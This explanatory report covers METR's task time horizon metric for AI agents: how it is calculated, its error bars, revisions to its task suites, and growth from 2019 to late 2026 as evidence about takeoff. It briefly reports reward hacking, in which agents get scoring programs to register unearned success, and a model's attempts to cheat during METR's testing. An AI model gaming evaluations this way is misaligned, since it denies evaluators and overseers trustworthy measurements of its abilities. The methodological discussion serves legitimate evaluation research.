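# Task time horizons as a measure of AI takeoff

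## What a task time horizon is and why it was proposed

A task time horizon measures what an AI system can do by itself, stated as the time a skilled person would need for the same work. A system with a horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of finishing a task that takes such a person two hours. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests the abilities of AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has kept publishing new figures. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, called METR's graph of these horizons the most famous chart in AI and said it might soon be obsolete.

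Time horizons are measured for AI agents. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and runs a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The same model may do better in one scaffold than in another, so a time horizon is strictly a property of the agent, not of the model.

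Much of the interest in horizons comes from an argument about takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some people expect this to take decades, others months. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that agents may come to do AI research, in which case better agents would speed up the research that produces still better ones. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* points to economic models in which this kind of automation produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate. In *The most important graph in AI*, Todd treats AI that can do AI research as the crucial threshold, and calls METR's graph perhaps the most important single piece of evidence that very capable AI will arrive soon.

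### Why benchmark scores cannot give a speed

"Years of progress in months" is a claim about a rate, which is the change in some quantity over time. For a car that quantity is distance, but AI progress has no obvious equivalent. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI needs a measure like the Celsius scale, where one more degree is the same amount hotter anywhere on the scale. Without that property, Lewis argues, talk of AI "accelerating" or "hitting the wall" has no clear meaning.

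The field mostly relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a percentage, but the ratio between two scores doesn't show how much better one model is than another. In Lewis's example, someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. Scores near the ends of the scale are even less informative. A model that scores zero may still have considerable abilities that the test was too hard to detect, and once a model scores 97%, its successors can gain at most three points, however much better they are.

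Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models solve most of its hardest tasks and it no longer separates the strong models from one another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, says that benchmarks are saturating faster and faster. Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one lets researchers compare strong models again, but it doesn't help them measure how fast models are improving, because the two tests share no unit and a score of 90% on the old one can't be meaningfully compared with 15% on the new one.

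Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 Anthropic model that could write a complex program in one go. Claude would get close to full marks on a test easy enough to distinguish between models like GPT-2, and GPT-2 would score zero on a test hard enough to challenge Claude. The limited range of each benchmark also hinders forecasting. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* observes that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027 or 2035, because nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

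The way designers choose questions also introduces bias. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known benchmarks, use questions that were filtered against the best language models of the day. Kwa and colleagues object that this skews any comparison with people, because the test then consists of questions that current models are bad at.

High scores were also hard to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post in which METR announced its measure, notes that the models of early 2025 beat experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, yet could not carry out a substantial project or even reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR suggested that agents seldom lack the knowledge or skill for a single step, and fail more often at stringing many steps together. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an agent fails at it, and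 in METR's tests it did. Models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours.

### The definition, and some example tasks

To find a time horizon, METR takes a set of tasks and establishes how long skilled people need for each. An agent then attempts every task several times. Its success rate falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a curve to the results. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate equals a chosen level, usually 50%. "Time horizon" without a number means the 50% horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

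The human completion times come from contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions as the agent and start without prior context on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

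Kwa and colleagues give these examples from their original set:

| Human completion time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the operating system) from four file names: run.sh, run.txt, run.py, run.md |
| 1 minute | Look up simple facts on Wikipedia and answer a question with them |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules |
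| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold gain, by writing custom code for graphics chips without breaking any of its functions |

Longer tasks involve different kinds of work. Tasks that take under a minute test little more than professional knowledge. A task of around ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step in a real software project, such as configuring a common package. A few of the tasks that take about an hour could be small paid jobs on their own. The eight-hour tasks are projects a company would find valuable.

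Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 tasks like the three-second question, each taking a person between 1 and 30 seconds, so that models from before 2023 would have something they could pass. They could then estimate a time horizon of about 2 seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Because both horizons are in the same unit, we can say that o3's is about 3,300 times as long as GPT-2's, a comparison that benchmark percentages don't allow.

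METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks but re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. A line from GPT-2 to a recent model on the single scale therefore combines estimates from different sets of tasks. This is tolerable because, for the models METR measured twice, the new estimates generally fell within the error bars of the old ones.

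METR's tasks also become saturated. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), refers to the growing difficulty of measurement. A time horizon has an advantage over a percentage score because its unit isn't tied to one set of tasks. METR can add longer tasks and keep reporting in hours, provided it can find out how long those tasks take people.

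Even a crude scale may be enough for forecasting. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. If every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, which is a little over three doublings, the date at which the trend reaches any given length would move by about two years. That error is large for some purposes but small compared with the disagreements about takeoff.

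Hours of human work are not a uniform scale of AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that advancing from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the horizon therefore describes task lengths, and drawing conclusions about ability from it requires a further argument.

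### What a horizon does not mean

A task time horizon describes the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Many people have read it as the length of time an agent can work unattended, which is what the name suggests. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, a horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning tasks that would occupy a person for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would revise it, and they have less to look up. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, restated the definition as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

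An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't be trusted with every task that takes less than two hours, because its success varies even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user doesn't know in advance which group a new task belongs to. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its results are quick to check. But when errors are serious or hard to spot, Kwa argues, some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. Kwa also warns against assuming that a doubled horizon doubles the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail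 in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of work measured. METR's main figures come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, in part because the models had poor vision. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Most jobs also involve other people, background knowledge and unwritten goals, so an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks falls far short of the ability to do a professional's full day of work.

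The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires judgement about what is worth measuring, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

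### Where the idea came from

The comparison with human time predates METR's use of it. Kwa and colleagues trace similar concepts to two reports from 2020. In one, Joseph Carlsmith examined how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. The other was Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when "transformative" AI would arrive. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, believed Cotra's report had a major influence on the views of many AI safety researchers. Cotra used "horizon length" to describe a feature of the training problem that helped determine how much data, and therefore how much computation, a model would need to learn.

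In 2023 Richard Ngo proposed rating finished AI systems by task length instead of treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single threshold. Ngo defined a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI would have to outdo people at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as writing large software applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Ngo judged the systems of the day to be one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

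That rating was an informed impression. In March 2025, METR added a way to measure a horizon, using timed people and repeated runs, but it supported a much narrower claim. Ngo's *t* covers most cognitive work and requires the system to beat experts, whereas a METR horizon covers one set of mainly software tasks and requires the agent to succeed half the time. METR's first forecasts nonetheless took their threshold from Ngo's scale, a horizon of one month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. They also chose a month because new employees start to be useful at about that point, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge of a job as a person does.

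## How a horizon is calculated from test runs

METR fits a curve to an agent's test results and reads the horizon off that curve. Most of the work goes into the tasks and the test runs, but for the strongest agents the choice of curve can change the estimated horizon by several hours.

### Tasks, timings and runs

TH1.1, the task suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short tasks that METR wrote for early models. Another 157 are from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people up to 30 hours. The last five are from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems. Each HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. METR groups similar tasks into families. In one family, for example,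 the tasks are to produce crossword puzzles of various sizes.

For HCAST, the people METR hires work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the human completion time. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicted the agents' success better than the ordinary average did. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without a usable timing.

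METR set task lengths differently for the other two sources. On RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates each task at eight hours. For the very short tasks, METR's staff answered questions in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds.

Before testing a new model, METR tries it on a small, separate set of tasks. Staff use these to choose a scaffold and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts every task in the main suite, working until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the small units of text that models process. In 2025 METR made about eight runs per task. Its results page now describes six, or roughly 1,000 runs per model. In theory these take about a day, but the evaluation usually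 takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff have to check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to register a success without doing the work as intended. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide how to score them.

METR counts every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. When a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at a human level. For HCAST, this is the target score that the people were also trying to reach, and for RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A run that gets most of the way to the pass mark still counts as a fail.

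### The success curve

The runs give METR an observed success rate for each task, which it can set against the human completion time. It then fits this formula to each agent separately:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, and t is the task's human completion time. The fit estimates h, the agent's 50% horizon, and β, the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and since σ(0) = 1/2, the predicted success rate is 50%.

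Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of h to t matters. Going from two minutes to four lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from two hours to four. This is easier to see if we rewrite the formula in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.86. A 30-minute task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so the odds of success are 4^0.86, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, and the odds are the other way round. The agent's full set of predictions looks like this:

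| Human completion time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The decline is gradual. This agent still completes almost a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and it fails more than a fifth of half-hour ones.

Solving the same equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

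At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the formula returns h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, which is about 0.2 when raised to the power 1/0.86, so the agent's 80% horizon is about 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes. With a slope twice as steep and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 54 minutes. An error in the slope therefore makes the 80% horizon wrong even if the 50% horizon is right.

METR finds h and β by maximum likelihood. For any candidate pair of values, the curve assigns a probability to each task, and from these one can calculate how probable the agent's actual record of passes and fails would have been. METR keeps the pair that makes the record most probable. In practice it maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

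w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the agent's observed success rate on the task and w is the weight METR gives the task.

The logarithms in this sum penalize confident mistakes heavily. If the curve gives a 50% chance of success and the agent fails, that run adds −0.69 to the sum before weighting. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance, a failure adds −6.9, so one failure on a task where success was nearly certain counts about as much as ten failures on tasks with even odds.

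The weights keep large families of similar tasks from dominating. An agent that can do one task in a family can probably do the rest, so twenty such tasks are much weaker evidence than twenty unrelated ones. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single unrelated task instead of 16 times. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. In a March 2026 review of its modelling, by Alexander Barry, METR found that dropping the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

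METR adapts item response theory, which examiners use to score tests. A standard version estimates the questions' difficulty and the candidates' ability together, from the answers alone. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of its human time, and estimates only the parameters that describe the agent. This gives a horizon directly in minutes, and an agent's horizon doesn't change when METR tests another agent. The drawback is that a task's assigned difficulty stays the same even if agents find the task much harder or easier than its human time would suggest.

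### Error bars, and why the growth rate is better known

METR would have got a somewhat different horizon for the same agent with a different set of tasks. It estimates how different using a bootstrap, a standard technique that imitates fresh samples by redrawing at random from the existing data, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. METR redraws task families first, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It then refits the curve to the redrawn data and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

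Redrawing only the runs would make the intervals far too narrow, because an agent tends to do the same thing each time it attempts a task. If every run were independent and METR's curve were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all fails, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Eight runs on one task are therefore much less informative than one run on each of eight tasks.

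The resulting intervals are wide. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, the estimate was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the 12 hours literally.

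An upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. To locate a 50% horizon from both sides, METR needs tasks that the agent usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 failed so few of the long tasks that some redraws included hardly any of those failures, and the point where the curve crossed 50% in those redraws was an extrapolation. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

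These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact when it redraws the data. ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in a reanalysis of METR's results, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the intervals widened by 14%.

A trend drawn through these points is less uncertain than the points themselves, because their errors are largely shared. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every agent's horizon comes out too long. To check whether the same tasks are hard for different models, Kwa and colleagues took the difference between each model's actual success rate on a task and the rate predicted from the task's length, then correlated these differences across pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.38, so models tend to do better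 or worse than predicted on the same tasks.

An error shared by all horizons changes the height of the trend line but not its slope. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the ratio between any two would still be right, and so would the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, or roughly plus or minus 19%. METR's estimates of individual frontier agents' horizons are all much less precise. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

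The same reasoning applies to comparisons between two agents. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap for most of their length, but that alone is little reason to doubt that the newer model is better, because a redrawn set of tasks that is unusually easy for one will usually be easy for the other. A proper comparison would calculate both horizons on each redrawn set and look at the spread of their ratio, which should be much narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.

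This protection fails for errors that affect strong and weak agents differently. ErnestScribbler gives an example that METR's public data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the estimated doubling time would be wrong too. METR has found an error of this kind in its own calculations.

### A mistake in the fit, and the curves METR could have used

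Until 3 March 2026, METR's code looked for the most probable curve but subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians use this kind of penalty, called regularisation, to keep a fit from running to extremes. Here there was no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, and the penalty made every curve a little too flat.

Flattening the curve lengthened the horizons of strong agents and shortened those of weak ones, so the mistake made the trend look steeper. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so most of the evidence about it comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through that evidence falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak agent, most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than its horizon, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length. When METR made the penalty too small to matter, the 50% horizons of recent models fell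 by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over two months of progress at the original seven-month doubling time.

The correction prompted the March 2026 review, in which Barry asked how much other defensible choices would change the results. In one case, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

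This happens because the fit heavily penalizes failures on easy tasks. Strong agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two, and a steep logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible. To accommodate them, the fit has to lower its predicted success rate on easy tasks. With only two adjustable numbers, it does this mainly by flattening the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer human time. With the easy failures gone, the curve could be steep again, so the 50% horizon dropped while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop, probably because it was the closest to the longest tasks in the suite, where few tasks constrain the curve. For such a model, part of the difference between a 9-hour and a 12-hour horizon reflects mistakes on tasks that take minutes.

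Barry then tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve, most of them chosen to reduce this sensitivity. One used a single slope for all agents. Two capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task had less effect on the fit. Others used curves of a different shape, including the Weibull curve that engineers and doctors use to model survival times, or fitted the curve by least squares, which penalizes confident wrong predictions less. Four used no formula and followed the observed success rates directly, for instance by averaging over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

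Across these methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. The horizons of most other models varied less. For recent models, the alternative curves mostly lowered the 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. METR's standard curve therefore gives relatively high 50% horizons for the newest models it covered, though the alternative estimates generally stayed within the published intervals.

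Barry tested the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the agents' actual results on the missing family. The curve with one slope for all agents predicted best. With only about 230 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each agent apparently adds more noise than information. With a common slope, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of a little over eight hours. Every agent's 80% horizon would also be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the 80% figure would add no further information about an agent.

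Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 26 AI models, and the common slope again predicted results more accurately than METR's separate slopes on all but one of 12 measures. They then improved on it by letting the relation between human time and difficulty curve, in the same way for every model. METR had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each model, and those did no better than the simple formula. The shared curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. This changes the horizons of models from around the time of GPT-4, moving some of them outside METR's original intervals.

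For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the common-slope curve, so the better method does little to narrow the range of estimates. In the review, Barry considered task selection a larger source of error than the choice of curve, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Refitting the existing runs cannot make up for the suite's lack of long tasks.

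## How horizons have grown from 2019 to late 2026

METR's estimates range from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about a working week for the best models of late 2026. The figures come from three task suites: TH1.0 (March 2025), TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026). Brackets show the 95% confidence intervals for the two Claude Opus models.

| Model | Release | Suite | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
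| GPT-2 | February 2019 | TH1.0 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | TH1.0 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | TH1.0 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.0 | 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.0 | about 1.5 to 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.0 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |
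| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | TH1.1 | around the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | TH2 | about a working week |

Two of these figures have changed since METR first published them. Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes, while METR's report on GPT-5 put it at 92 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The difference is small compared with the usual error bars. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes when it added the model to the chart in February 2026, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in March, when it removed the mistaken penalty from its curve fitting.

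If we count a working week as 40 hours, the last horizon in the table is about 72,000 times the first. That is 16 doublings in a little under eight years, or one every 5.8 months. The average doubling time shortened from nearly seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to about five between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. These are rough estimates, since each uses only two models and the second compares horizons measured on different suites.

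The record also has gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. It has limited staff, prioritizes evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI, and may publish an estimate long after a model's release. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 came out in 2026 without getting a TH1.1 figure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). There are therefore few dependable points for the middle of 2026, between Opus 4.6 and the models in the November update.

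### How the switch to TH1.1 changed the trend

TH1.0 had about 170 tasks, and its successor has 228, including more long ones. METR also moved its test runs to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the new horizon estimates fell within the old intervals, but some changed considerably. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from nine minutes to four, and the original GPT-4 from five minutes to four.

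These changes steepened the trend. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1.0 to 131 days on TH1.1, which raised the growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Lowering the horizons of the older models, which are at the start of this period, makes the trend line steeper. For the whole period since 2019, METR still gave a doubling time of about seven months.

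A fifth is a large change for a number that had looked robust. ErnestScribbler's variations changed it less than half as much, but they altered the human completion times and not the set of tasks. A change from, say, 150 days to 130 could therefore result entirely from changing the tasks.

### Doubling times for different periods

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that were at the frontier when they came out. The slope gives the number of doublings per day. The doubling time depends on which models are included, and people have quoted figures from three to seven months or more for what sounds like the same trend.

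The seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa and colleagues and covers 2019 to early 2025. Growth looked faster by August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of around 185 days for 2024 and around 135 days for 2025 up to the release of GPT-5. After TH1.1 came out, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The most recent figure, from METR's November 2026 update, is a doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news outlet The Information.

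| Period | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1.0 | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4-fold |
| 2024 | TH1.0 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | TH1.0 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | TH1.0 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Pace at the start of 2026 | TH1.1 | about 110 days | 10-fold |
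| Pace in the November 2026 update | TH2 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

Newsroom America mistakenly describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months. METR first announced a doubling time of seven months, in March 2025. The four-month figure comes from TH1.1 and covers the years since 2023.

The estimates for short periods are the least reliable. About 230 days passed between the start of 2025 and ryan_greenblatt's post, enough for 1.7 doublings at 135 days each. If the ratio between the horizons of the first and last models in that window is wrong by 30%, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 110 to 175 days. The same error in the ratio between the horizons of GPT-2 and o3, which are nearly 12 doublings apart, would change the doubling time by about 3%.

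Even so, noise alone can't easily explain the speed-up. The faster pace first appeared in 2024 and has lasted through two more years of new models and two changes of suite. The time scale probably exaggerated growth in 2024, because Fithian found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty, and frontier models crossed that range just as the trend steepened. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and o3 was well past 30 minutes by April 2025. The scale can't explain the later growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and horizons have kept growing at least as fast in that range.

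A tenfold increase per year is the same as a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November update shows the same pace that *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated from TH1.1 at the start of 2026 (the last two rows of the table). On these figures, growth was fast throughout 2026 but did not speed up. That fits a one-off change of pace around 2024 about as well as a curve that keeps bending upward.

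### Why TH1.1 stopped working at 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

The suite had too few tasks for models that strong. Only 31 of its 228 tasks count as long, and the longest take people about 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the others. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in repeated attempts, including four reliably.

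A calculation with METR's own formula shows that the suite measures horizons poorly beyond that point. If the success curve has a slope of 0.86, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would pass about 65% of eight-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks, and an agent with a 32-hour horizon would pass about 77% and 51%. The second agent's horizon is twice as long, yet it would pass only about four more of 31 long tasks. Two tasks that happen to suit it, or two with a fault in the scoring program, would account for half that difference.

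Saturation also makes the analyst's choices matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the review that followed the March correction, uses that correction as an example. When there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, most reasonable curves cross 50% at nearly the same place.

Models may have kept improving past 16 hours, and METR could still tell that they were strong, because the lower end of an interval remains informative after the upper end has become useless. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is more than twice the estimate for GPT-5 from six months earlier.

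### What TH2 added

METR responded with TH2, a suite that includes tasks it estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. Kinniment and colleagues presented TH2 on 20 November 2026 as evidence about the abilities that matter for speeding up AI R&D. The suite also has more open-ended tasks, including a few that call for judgement, on which models did much worse.

With these tasks, METR could again measure the time horizons of the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, whereas TH1.1 became unreliable at 16 hours. METR found no break in the exponential trend.

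Measurements on the long tasks are less precise because, as Faisal notes, most of the human completion times in TH2 are estimates. TH1.1 already relied on estimates for most of its long tasks, but most of its short and medium-length tasks, which determined the horizons of earlier models, had timings from real attempts. An error in the estimates would therefore change the horizons of the newest models but not those of older ones, which would change the doubling time. If people could do TH2's week-long tasks in half the estimated time, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be about 20 hours. Growth since Opus 4.5, a year earlier, would then be about fourfold instead of eightfold, and the doubling time over that year would be nearly six months instead of four. Nobody has shown that METR's estimates are off by that much, but the most recent part of the trend depends on them more than any earlier part did.

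### Forecasts and outcomes

In the best-known forecast, from March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend since 2019 and expected AI to reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between 2028 and 2031. Getting there from o3's 110 minutes takes six and a half doublings, which at seven months each would end in early 2029. The same trend gives a horizon of about 12 hours in November 2026, but the actual figure was more than three times as high.

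A month of work is two doublings from 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in mid-2027, before the forecast range begins. If the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, they would still reach it around the start of 2028. The 2025 forecast now looks late because it assumed the long-run pace would continue, but progress sped up.

Some people had expected much more from 2025. In the August post, ryan_greenblatt recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just been measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours half a year later.

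*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, included a graph of 80% horizons. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo pointed out that the graph's fastest-growing curve reached four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models, and the reader did not see how any model could improve eightfold by December. No model did, and even Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about an hour.

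A third forecast, in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, was that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, accounted for a sizeable share of spending on computation. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the forecast extends through 2027.

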